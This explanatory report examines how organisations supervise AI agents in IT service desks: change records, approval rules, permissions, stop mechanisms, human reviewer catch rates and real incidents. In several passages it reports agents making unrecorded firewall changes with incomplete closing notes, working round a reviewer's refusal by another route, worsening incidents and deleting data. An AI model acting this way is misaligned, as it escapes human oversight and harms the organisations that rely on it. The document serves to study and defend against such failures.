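These rules often apply to an agent's fix, even though the work began as an incident. Suppose staff at a branch office can't reach the expenses service. The agent finds that a firewall is blocking the office's new network addresses, adds a rule to allow them, and closes the incident with the note "connectivity restored". The agent has changed a security control without a change record.

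The missing change record causes problems later. Nobody has assessed whether the new rule lets in more than the branch office. If an engineer replaces the firewall that weekend using the last approved settings, the office will lose access again on Monday. If an intruder gets in through the rule a month later, investigators won't find it in the change records for that week. The monthly report shows a quick repair and no changes, which makes the agent look effective and harmless.

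The simplest safeguard is to make the firewall tool reject any command that doesn't include the number of an approved change. The incident and the change then have separate, linked records. For a standard change, the ticketing system can create the record immediately, with almost no delay to the repair.

An organisation should pre-approve specific actions rather than a whole agent, because a standard (pre-approved) change is a procedure and an agent may choose different steps each time. Microsoft says its SRE agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, which can create, alter or delete almost anything in a customer's cloud. "Repairs by the SRE agent" is therefore too broad to be a standard change. A narrow enough one would be "Restart one of the four copies of the expenses service, at most twice an hour, if the other three are healthy".

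Organisations also feel pressure to skip the process. ITmedia's *ネットワーク運用、AIにどこまで任せる？* reports on a survey that the research firm Omdia ran for Cisco, which sells network equipment. Of 1,000 people responsible for IT and network decisions, 57% said their change process can't keep up with the speed they need. A reasonable response is to turn normal changes that are frequent and have gone well many times into standard changes with tight limits. Labelling every repair an emergency to save time would make the label meaningless. The engineer on duty should decide what counts as an emergency, and the agent can at most suggest it.

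### Four questions about an action

In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, 45% of respondents reported difficulty in defining when agents may act alone and when they need approval. TOPdesk's *Human-in-control AI*, from a company that sells ITSM software, would take people out of the loop only if a task is low-stakes, well understood and easy to recover from. That is sensible but leaves a lot to judgment. A more specific rule asks four questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

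1. Could a mistake do serious harm that nobody can undo? If so, a person approves the action first, unless a program can establish beforehand that the action is right.
2. Would the action give anyone more access, affect an administrator's account or alter a security control? If so, the owner of whatever is at risk approves it, unless a written policy already allows that exact action.
3. Would the result be hard to check? If neither a program nor the user can confirm it within 15 minutes, a person approves the action.
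4. Could a mistake affect more than ten people? If so, somebody monitors the action live and has a tested way to stop it.

If every answer is "no", the agent can act without approval, and reviewers check a sample of its work later. The limits of 15 minutes and ten people are arbitrary, and a hospital would probably choose lower ones.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Privilege | Ease of checking | Users affected | Arrangement |
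|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting an ordinary employee's password | The password, yes. What an impostor has read, no | Access to one account | Easy beforehand, through a phone the employee registered earlier | One | The agent acts alone after the phone check, with later review |
| Installing a listed program on one laptop | Usually | None beyond the approved list | Easy, by reading the installed version | One | The agent acts alone, with later review |
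| Adding an employee to a group | The membership, yes. What she has read, no | More access | The directory shows the membership, but only the owner knows if it is right | One directly, but the group's files may concern thousands | The owner of the group's data approves |
| Restarting one of several identical servers | Usually | No new access | Easy, within minutes | Possibly hundreds | Live monitoring |
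| Editing a firewall rule | The rule, yes. An intrusion, no | Alters a security control | Hard, because a test can't cover all possible traffic | Possibly everyone | The network or security team approves |
| Deleting data | Only from a backup | Depends on the data | Hard to know who will need it | Varies | The owner of the data approves |

Password resets show why the first question needs its exception. Giving a thief a new password can do lasting harm, so without the exception a person would have to approve every reset. But a prompt on the employee's own phone is a better check of who is typing than a technician who approves resets all day. The exception doesn't cover deleting old project files, because no lookup can establish that nobody will want them.

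How much supervision an action needs depends on its target as well as the type of action. A person should approve a reset for an administrator's account. Installing a program on 2,000 laptops at once needs at least live monitoring, even if the program is on the approved list. A change to group membership may need no individual approval if company policy already gives everyone in sales access to the sales folder and a program can read the employee's department from the personnel system.

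Vendors disagree about restarts. Microsoft recommends Review mode for incidents on production systems, which customers and staff use, and lets the agent act alone on test systems. Ivanti, which sells IT management software, recommends letting AI restart failed services by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026). The better choice depends on what else is running. A failed restart does little harm if three other servers carry the load. But an engineer should approve restarting the only database server, because if it fails to start again, the services that depend on it stop working and half-finished transactions may be lost.

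### Should recoverability decide?

The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* argues that recoverability should determine how much autonomy businesses give their agents. There is a good case for this, because nobody can predict every mistake an agent will make, but engineers can test on a copy whether they can restore a system. The principle also gives businesses a reason to make more actions reversible. If "deleting" a file only moves it to a holding area for 30 days, staff can undo a mistaken deletion within that time, so the agent can have more freedom.

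But an undo only helps if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the holding area keeps deleted files for 30 days and the owner of a file looks for it on day 45, it is gone. Users also suffer until the mistake is undone, as with STRATUS's failed repairs, and even a minute of downtime matters to staff submitting a tender five minutes before the deadline.

Undoing one change can destroy other people's work. Suppose an agent damages a hundred directory entries in the morning and an administrator restores last night's copy in the afternoon. The restore also erases every legitimate change staff made that day, including the removal of an employee dismissed at noon. Undoing a change may also be impossible, for instance if the agent's permissions let it delete the backups.

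If a group change gives someone access to a salary list, reversing the change doesn't erase what they have read, just as a disclosed password can't be made secret again. Requiring approval for every action that can't be undone would also be too strict in some cases. A message that says "We have received your ticket" can't be recalled, but no manager needs to approve it.

Vendors differ on whether an agent should need approval to send messages. Microsoft's Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. Microsoft says the agent can send emails and post in Teams without asking unless the customer adds further rules. The agent could therefore need approval to restart a test server but not to email 5,000 customers, even though only the restart is easy to put right. TOPdesk, by contrast, would let AI tag an internal field on its own but not send a reply to a user.

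### Modes and escalation thresholds in products

ServiceNow lets customers set supervised mode separately for each tool, so that a person oversees what the agent does with it. An agent could look up an account freely but wait for a person before ordering a laptop. An earlier TechTarget report described a single setting for the whole agent, which either needed approval for everything or ran autonomously. Separate settings are more useful, but someone has to configure them. eesel AI, which sells its own support agents, warns customers in *ServiceNow AI agent tools* not to assume that supervision applies to every tool automatically.

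Microsoft separates an agent's run mode, which determines whether it asks before acting, from its permissions, which determine which systems it can reach. Microsoft stresses that the agent can act only if both allow it. For example, an agent in Autonomous mode with read-only permissions can't restart anything on its own authority. An agent in Review mode with broad permissions can still make major changes if someone carelessly approves a single request.

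Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch the kinds of action they consistently approve to Autonomous. Security alerts stay in Review, while daily health checks and cost reports can run unattended. Two to four weeks gives little evidence about rare actions. If the agent proposes five restarts a week and all are approved, there are only 20 approvals after four weeks. Even if all 20 were right, the true error rate could be around 15%, by the same calculation as for a clean audit. Approval also shows only that a person agreed with the proposal.

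In either mode, escalation thresholds determine when the agent should pass a ticket to a person. ServiceNow told TechTarget that its agents "know what they don't know" and that customers set their own thresholds during installation. Will McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, wondered how well organisations would work out those thresholds on their own.

Atlassian advises against relying on an agent to judge its own confidence, and the evidence on false successes supports that advice. Its suggested triggers include missing information, a change above a set size and any action that would cross a policy limit. For the VPN ticket, the agent might have to escalate if:

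- its first repair didn't restore the connection
- the employee mentions a lost or stolen device
- her department in the personnel system doesn't match the access she wants
- the repair would alter more than one account
- ten minutes have passed.

A program can test all of these except perhaps the second, which would need a language model to recognise that "I left my laptop on the train" describes a lost device. A confidence score can be an extra trigger if the organisation has checked past scores against actual outcomes.

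Thresholds need adjusting after launch. If the agent escalates often, ServiceNow's monitoring product flags the pattern and suggests remedies, and the service-desk manager can rewrite the support articles the agent consults. The manager can also intervene in the agent's work at any time. A sudden fall in escalations deserves as much attention as a rise, because it may mean either that the articles have improved or that the agent has started to guess.

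### Technical limits that make supervision possible

An agent's model may misread an instruction never to touch the payroll server, so removing the agent's permission to reach the server is a firmer control. *If AI agents are autonomous, do they still need human managers?* (Struble and McKinlay, 2026), a ServiceNow article, advises managers to define permissions and constraints before they deploy an agent. The main controls are as follows.

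Each agent should have its own account. If five agents and a technician share one, nobody can tell from the log which of them deleted a file, and an administrator can't cut off access for one without cutting off access for all six. Microsoft's agent has an Azure managed identity, an account that belongs to the software rather than to a person.

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent's account should have only the permissions its tasks require. An agent that unlocks ordinary accounts doesn't need control over administrators' accounts or access to email. According to eesel AI, an agent in ServiceNow can either inherit the roles of whoever starts it or run as an "AI user" with fixed roles. An agent that inherits roles becomes very powerful whenever an administrator uses it, but customers can reduce this risk because ServiceNow lets them remove some of the inherited roles. If the roles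 are fixed, an ordinary employee might get the agent to do something she couldn't do herself, so there needs to be a check on who is asking.

When the Azure agent's own account lacks a permission, the agent can temporarily use the permissions of a person who has its administrator role. Even a read-only agent can therefore change a system if an administrator agrees. According to Microsoft, the button for this reads "Grant permissions" instead of "Approve action", and the result includes the name of the person who granted them. An administrator who clicks through both kinds of prompt by habit could give the agent far broader permissions than its designers did.

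**Short-lived credentials.** Agents often prove their identity to other systems with a token, a piece of data that works like a temporary key. If a token expires after an hour, a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it. Expiry does little to limit what the agent itself can do, because the agent can usually get a new token automatically.

A **policy check between the agent and its tools**, like the program that Gao and colleagues built, receives each command before it reaches the target system. Microsoft lets customers set each tool to allow, ask or deny, and add "hooks", which run a safety check before or after a particular tool call. Before a restart, for example, a hook could count how many other copies of the service are healthy. Such checks work best with narrow tools, because a program can judge a request to "unlock account 4471" much more easily than an arbitrary series of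 commands.

**Rate and spending limits.** A service desk that normally unlocks 15 accounts an hour, and 60 an hour on Monday mornings, might limit its agent to 80 an hour. A faulty agent could then wrongly unlock at most 80 accounts an hour. The limit has to cover all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with a limit of 80 each could unlock 800 an hour. A spending limit similarly restricts agents that can order equipment or start cloud servers. It should also cover the cost of running the model, since an agent that keeps retrying a repair that can't succeed can run up a large bill.

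Supervisors need a way to stop the agent that works even during an outage. Stopping the model doesn't cancel commands it has already sent, and other systems may still be working through a queue of them, so a proper stop also blocks the agent's account at the policy check. Disabling the account may not be enough, since some systems keep accepting a token until it expires. Stopping partway through a task can also do harm, for instance if the agent has removed an employee from her old group but hasn't yet added her to the new one. The supervisor therefore needs a list of unfinished work and colleagues who can take over the tickets. A desk that has halved its staff since the agent arrived may have too few people to do this.

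**Logs.** A useful log records the evidence the agent had when it acted, in addition to the details it wrote in the VPN ticket. ServiceNow says customers can filter its execution logs by version. This helps an investigator find out whether errors began when somebody edited the agent's instructions. Microsoft also points customers to the audit logs of the cloud the agent is working on. For example, when Microsoft's agent works on Amazon's cloud, Amazon's log can record the agent's tool calls. Such a log is independent evidence only if the agent has no permission to alter it.

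### What organisations say they do

*Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents to a Riverbed survey said their organisation hesitates to let AI make operational decisions without human approval. Only 24% said they extensively trust AI recommendations with limited human review. Riverbed, which sells software for monitoring networks and applications, surveyed 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries.

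In the same survey, 90% of respondents want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, according to Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*. Their organisations have automated 19% of their IT operations on average, and 41% of respondents consider their environment ready for autonomy. More worryingly, 51% said they lack enough oversight of their agents' performance and reliability. Such an organisation can't tell whether its approvals are catching anything, and it has no good basis for removing them.

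ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* reports that technical specialists were less confident in their employer's governance of AI than respondents overall (36% against 42%). Only 17% of the specialists expected fully autonomous agents to become a large part of how their employer works in the next few years.

Other surveys seem to contradict Riverbed's. Ivanti (2026) surveyed 3,900 employees, including 1,500 IT professionals. According to Help Net Security, 47% of the IT professionals said AI restarts services or processes on its own in their organisation, and 46% said it applies patches or other fixes. But 55% would never rely on AI without human review for a serious incident. Cisco (2026) claims 80% of network operators accept "high or full AI autonomy" on live networks.

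Much of the disagreement probably comes from the wording of the questions. Nispel, an executive at the network company Extreme Networks, describes a survey in *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking*. In that survey, 89% of leaders would trust agents to take specific, narrow actions on a network without oversight, but only 10% would allow fully autonomous decisions. Similarly, a manager could truthfully tell Riverbed that her company hesitates over "operational decisions" and tell Ivanti that the company's software restarts failed processes.

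Cisco's figures suggest that respondents don't always take such questions literally. It reports that 24% of respondents endorse full autonomy with no human oversight, but also that all 1,396 want approval gates and a way to override the agent. All of these surveys come from companies that sell agents or software for controlling them, and none of the figures measures what the agents were permitted to do.

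### Moving people away from individual tickets

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, says it changed how people and AI shared its own operations work several times in two years. In late 2024, people handled every ticket, and AI suggested a response based on a documented procedure or a past ticket. By the third quarter of 2025, an agent responded first to low-risk, predictable requests, and a person stepped in if the agent's confidence score was low. The concern at that stage was that reviewers might be approving the output without checking it.

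From early 2026, Thoughtworks' agents planned repairs, tested them in an isolated environment and closed the tickets, while people oversaw the process. Cost became the main constraint. In September the company decided to have "decision models" sort the tickets. These models classify requests quickly and cheaply and don't generate long text. Each ticket is then either repaired automatically or escalated. People observe the system or help it, but no longer intervene in individual tasks. Thoughtworks calls this "no-human operations", although its description still includes people who set limits, maintain the standard repairs and decide whether the system is behaving properly.

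The company argues that this moves the main risk from single incidents to the "control plane", its term for the software and rules that govern how agents sort, decide and act. That seems right, since a wrong repair in the library is applied to every matching ticket, as could also happen with Flow's one-click workflows. Any edit to the library, an approval rule or an escalation threshold should therefore go through the change process, usually as a normal change.

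Thoughtworks' account is weak evidence that the arrangement works. It gives no figures for wrong repairs, reopened tickets or escalations, and Thoughtworks advises clients to build or buy the kind of control software its approach requires.

ITSM.tools' *Agentic AI in ITSM*, by the ITSM specialist Mathies Wähner, argues that support staff constantly correct their own organisation's flaws. For example, they reroute tickets with the wrong category and call the colleague who really runs a system instead of the one listed. Hardly any of these corrections appear in the documented process, so an agent that follows it will quickly repeat the flaws. Wähner would require a named role, not just "the team", that can accept or override each action.

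Wähner offers no data, but his argument points to problems that live monitoring could miss, such as outdated records. A dashboard shows that a ticket went to the team on record, but it doesn't show that the team handed the system over in March. An organisation that moves its technicians away from tickets could still have them handle a small random share from start to finish and report every time they had to depart from the written process.

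## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

An approval step protects a system only if the approver recognises bad proposals. In five recent experiments, reviewers caught between 14% and 76% of the mistakes they were shown. None of the experiments used IT tickets or server repairs, so service-desk staff and on-call engineers might do better or worse.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

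Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors, describes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, such as approving a restart the agent should never have proposed. They make errors of omission when they miss something the machine didn't flag, such as a full disk the agent's summary leaves out.

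Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts, needs a different remedy from excessive trust in the agent. A technician may trust the agent too much even on her first prompt of the day, before she is tired, and sending her fewer prompts won't change that.

Both ideas are older than language models. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on AI coding tools, describes earlier research on both. Between 1948 and 1950, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals became much less accurate within half an hour. In a 1999 flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues gave some participants an automated aid that occasionally failed to alert them to a problem. Those participants missed 41% of these problems, while people without the aid missed 3%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds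 evidence of the same bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis, though its strength varies with the task and the interface.

An early trial with language models in security work provides little evidence about either effect. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the security company eSentire studied 45 analysts who put more than 3,000 questions to GPT-4 over ten months. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that only 4% of the questions asked for a recommendation, so the analysts mostly made the decisions themselves. These figures don't show how often they accepted a wrong answer.

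### What approval rates show

Some of the best data on how people supervise agents concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, while the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes the second figure as a sign that many users click without reading, but the figure alone can't establish that. If 98% of the agent's commands are right, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or they may want a different plan more often.

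Experienced users seem to move from approving each action to watching the agent work. Blockchain News, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says they step in when something seems unusual. Part of the increase in interruptions may also occur because users who have switched off the prompts can stop a bad action only by interrupting. Anthropic's own text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that some users may simply be adjusting the default settings to their taste.

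People who review finished code also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Over 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this best, but they didn't measure code quality, and the agents may have improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a similar rise in approvals in the same data, but no significant decline in how varied, technical or constructive the comments were. Managers therefore probably can't spot complacent reviewers from the wording of their comments.

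In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners describe becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. If a product stops asking about actions its user has often approved, it may therefore be responding to haste rather than trust. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a security case in which analysts first verified every AI-suggested alert by hand, then intervened only when necessary once the assistant had proved accurate. That change could reflect good judgment or complacency, and nobody can tell without knowing which of the assistant's suggestions were wrong.

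### Experiments with known mistakes

In the largest experiment of this kind, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

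Fatigue explains only the smaller part of this, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The testers also had less to lose than an engineer working on her own systems, because their test environment contained no real projects.

The company had an interest in the result because it was about to replace most of these prompts with a classifier, a model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, which suggests that adding a person as a second check would catch few of them. In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic's agents had attempted in real sessions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step back for somebody who already reviews every action carefully.

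Four smaller experiments had higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed each of 80 volunteers six acceptable and six forbidden office actions. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report and then asks to send the report to the auditor, so nothing in the final request looks wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of these, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for.

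In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings.

| What people reviewed | Reviewers | Mistakes caught | Correct items rejected |
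|---|---|---|---|
| Coding commands | 1,053 paid testers | 14% | Not reported |
| Office actions | 80 volunteers | 45% to 76%, depending on the display | 8% to 14% |
| Everyday actions, such as payments and messages | 34 people who approved every action | 60% | 6% |
| Answers from a web-browsing agent | 12 technology workers | 54% | 4% |
| AI ratings of teaching videos | Experts | 44% | 10% |

The figures for the web-browsing agent are calculated from the averages in the paper. Reviewers caught the smallest share of mistakes in the coding test, the only one in which mistakes were rare. Half of the office actions were forbidden, and people who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. An approver at a well-run service desk might see one bad proposal in fifty, which is closer to the rate in the coding test.

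Participants who accepted wrong answers from the web-browsing agent often said that its process looked reasonable. In an earlier session, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, though the basket held only two. An engineer who reads an agent's account of a tidy investigation could make the same mistake. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), few participants noticed when a compromised agent was misleading them, and technical experts often did no better than others.

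There is much less evidence from live operations. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) examined 156 production incidents and found that AI tools for on-call staff reduced routine work, but most cases still needed human decisions. It doesn't report how good those decisions were. In security operations, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how alert design changes what analysts do.

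### The cost of reviewing everything

Suppose an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each. The reviews take 333 hours a day, which is the work of about 42 full-time reviewers. If 2% of the actions are wrong and the reviewers catch 60% of those, they stop 120 a day and miss 80. If they caught 13.6%, the rate in the coding test, they would miss 173.

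The reviewers would also reject some correct actions. If they rejected 6%, as Yan's participants did, they would hold up 588 correct actions a day, nearly five for every mistake they stopped.

The organisation could instead have two people review only the 500 riskiest actions, which would take them about 17 hours in total. Suppose those 500 include 100 of the 200 wrong actions, and the reviewers, with less to read, catch 80% of those 100. They would miss 20 and never see the other 100, so 120 mistakes would get through, compared with 80 when 42 people read everything. Selective review does better only if reading everything would catch fewer than 40% of the mistakes, if the mistakes that selective review lets through are minor, or if automatic checks find them soon afterwards.

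*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the first of these possibilities. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on her first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. If the system sends her all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones get through. If it sends her only the riskiest 64%, 42% of the dangerous ones get through. An attacker could exploit the same decline by hiding one malicious action among dozens of harmless ones. But Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, so the model shows only that more review could make a system less safe.

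### Should agents answer alerts first?

On-call engineers take turns answering alerts about live services, often at night. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, argues that agents should answer first, fix what they can, and page a person only for new problems. Some evidence supports the view that approval is often a formality. The commentary *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found that approval by external change boards slowed delivery and had no link to fewer failed changes.

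In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026) replies to Tane that an on-call agent is a control system, because it continually acts on the service to keep it healthy. He expects such agents to resolve many incidents, but he worries about an incident that an agent can't resolve but tries to, making things worse before any person is involved. Engineers would then have to understand the original fault and the agent's changes together, perhaps while the agent is still making more.

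In the earlier example of the slow expenses service, the agent might restart the service and then double its connection pools, which would leave two other applications short of database connections. The agent might then restart those too. An engineer who joined forty minutes later would find three failing services, only one of which had the original fault.

Hochstein has no data on how often this will happen, but the scenario is plausible because agents in *Incident-Arena* often spoiled a correct repair by making further changes. Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising that it can't handle the problem, so a fixed escalation trigger would be safer here too. After one failed repair, the agent could page an engineer, and the policy check could block the agent's changes until the engineer gives it back control.

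Others would keep human approval only for a few high-impact actions. Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Nispel goes further in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, where he says he thinks people should judge outcomes and boundaries rather than individual actions. His example shows the weakness of judging outcomes. A home-made agent fixes a network fault at 4 a.m. and makes three other changes, all broader than intended. The person who reads the logs in the morning sees a stable network and moves on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues on similar grounds that people need to supervise an agent while it runs because checking its output afterwards isn't enough.

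There is a stronger case for requiring human approval of a few agent actions than of all or none. An engineer who gets three requests a day has time to look at the system before she answers. Whether she notices a mistake still depends on the information in the request and how well she knows the system.

### Technicians who seldom handle tickets

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out a contradiction in automation. Designers leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, but because it usually works, those people get little practice at doing its job. The commentary that recounts her work describes the same problem in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which 228 people died after the autopilot disengaged and pilots with too little manual practice had to take over.

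Service desk technicians can quickly lose practice when an agent handles most of their tickets. Suppose ten technicians share a VPN fault that occurs 20 times a month, so each fixes it about twice a month. If an agent takes 95% of these tickets, one a month reaches a person, and each technician sees the fault about once every ten months. That ticket is also likely to be one the agent couldn't solve, so the technician faces a harder case with less practice. A technician hired after the agent was introduced may never have fixed a routine case of the fault.

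This loss of skill also makes human approval a weaker check. Someone who hasn't edited a firewall rule for a year is less likely to notice that the agent's proposed rule is too broad. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias also undermines competence by discouraging people from reasoning and checking for themselves. There is little direct evidence of how fast IT support staff lose their skills, so organisations rely largely on the experience of aviation.

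Giving technicians a random share of ordinary tickets, as suggested earlier for finding flaws in the documented process, would also keep them in practice. At a desk with 1,000 tickets a month, a 5% share at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours of staff time a month. Engineers could practise server repair on a test copy with a planted fault and the agent switched off. Timing them would show whether they could still manage without the agent.

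### Which changes to review have evidence behind them?

The best-supported change is to give reviewers more information. Hossain and colleagues compared four displays, with 20 people using each.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Acceptable actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
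| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display shows a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the events that support it, but doesn't call the action a violation. Its advantage over the plain log is uncertain. After adjustment, the difference could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. When the problem ran through several intermediate steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with the last display and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

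Organising the evidence can also mislead reviewers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed each requirement of a task and marked whether the agent had met it. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, and their accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%. But the paper's averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so accuracy rose only because they rejected fewer correct answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6.

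The source of the evidence may explain why the two studies differ. The marks in the second study repeated the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly assessed a requirement as met, the display showed a tick. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a separate record of what the agent had done. A service desk should also take the facts it shows reviewers from separate records. The prompt "Restore VPN access?" gives a manager almost no information on which to base a decision. She could make an informed decision if the prompt showed that the personnel system removed the employee from the group last night, that her new post doesn't include remote access, and that the group also opens the finance files.

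Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. An engineer would write down her own diagnosis of the alert before opening the agent's. This takes too long for routine approvals, but not for a firewall change or a database restart.

The evidence for giving reviewers fewer prompts is mixed. The decline over long coding sessions supports doing so, as does *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, which some did to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. But in Yan's experiment, people who decided on all 18 actions blocked 60% of the overreach, while those who decided on only 10, because a model handled the rest, blocked 54%. People who wrote their own standing rules got about 11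 prompts and blocked only 40%, mainly because they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts at a busy service desk. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so a team's confidence in its approvals is poor evidence that they work.

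How an organisation reduces approval prompts also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several methods, including approving a whole plan at once and granting permission for a whole session. Session-wide permission removes the reviewer's later decisions. A reviewer who approves a plan is at least asked to think about the goal, but she can't see from the plan what the agent will do if a step fails.

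An organisation can measure its own catch rate by planting test cases. A service desk could slip 50 wrong proposals a month into its approval queue and block them from running even if someone approves them. If reviewers caught 30, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% range of about 46% to 72%. Reviewers might also be more careful if they know that tests occur, but the experiments above used planted mistakes only to measure attention, not to test whether planting them improves it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals by one person, but didn't test either idea.

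A reviewer who catches a mistake also needs the agent to abide by her refusal. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent kept going by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. If an engineer refuses a firewall rule that would expose the payroll server, the agent might next propose moving the server to a network where no rule is needed. The policy check should therefore record the outcome the engineer refused, in this case outside access to payroll, and block every command that would cause it.

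## What has gone wrong when agents acted on live systems and accounts?

Since July 2025, reports have linked AI agents to a deleted company database, a 13-hour service interruption at Amazon, two security incidents at Meta and the loss of a finished television season. None of these cases comes from an employee service desk, but several of the agents were doing work similar to a service desk's, such as resetting passwords or repairing a live service. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes 2026 incidents of a different kind, in which AI laboratories' models broke out of test environments.

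Three separate causes can contribute when an agent does harm on a live system or account. The model may have made a wrong decision, choosing an action that a competent technician with the same information would have rejected. The agent may have had excessive permissions, meaning more power than its task required. Or a check that would have stopped the action before it did harm may have been missing. If an agent asked to tidy up old files deletes a customer database, the model made a wrong decision, but somebody also gave the agent permission to delete the database, and nobody required approval. Companies and journalists often conflate these causes when they argue over whether "AI" or "user error" caused an incident.

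### Instagram accounts handed to strangers

The case closest to service-desk work concerns password resets. In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant for people locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts. In spring 2026, attackers asked it for a way to reset the password, as any locked-out user would. The assistant could trigger an email with a reset link without staff involvement.

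According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system sent the link to whatever email address the requester gave, even if it had no connection to the account. The recipient could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. SecurityWeek explains that the number of victims may be lower, because some resets may have come from the accounts' real owners. The intruders could read private messages, but Meta says it doesn't know what, if anything, they looked at. Accounts reportedly taken over include those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the Obama White House.

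The abuse began around 17 April, and Meta discovered it about six weeks later, on 31 May. It affected up to 450 accounts a day on average. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that security researchers had publicised the takeovers on X that weekend, and that Telegram users had reportedly discussed the weakness since March. Meta's letter doesn't explain how the company found out. Its own measures of the tool's performance may not have revealed the abuse, since a takeover would look like a successful resolution in which someone asked for a link, received it and logged in.

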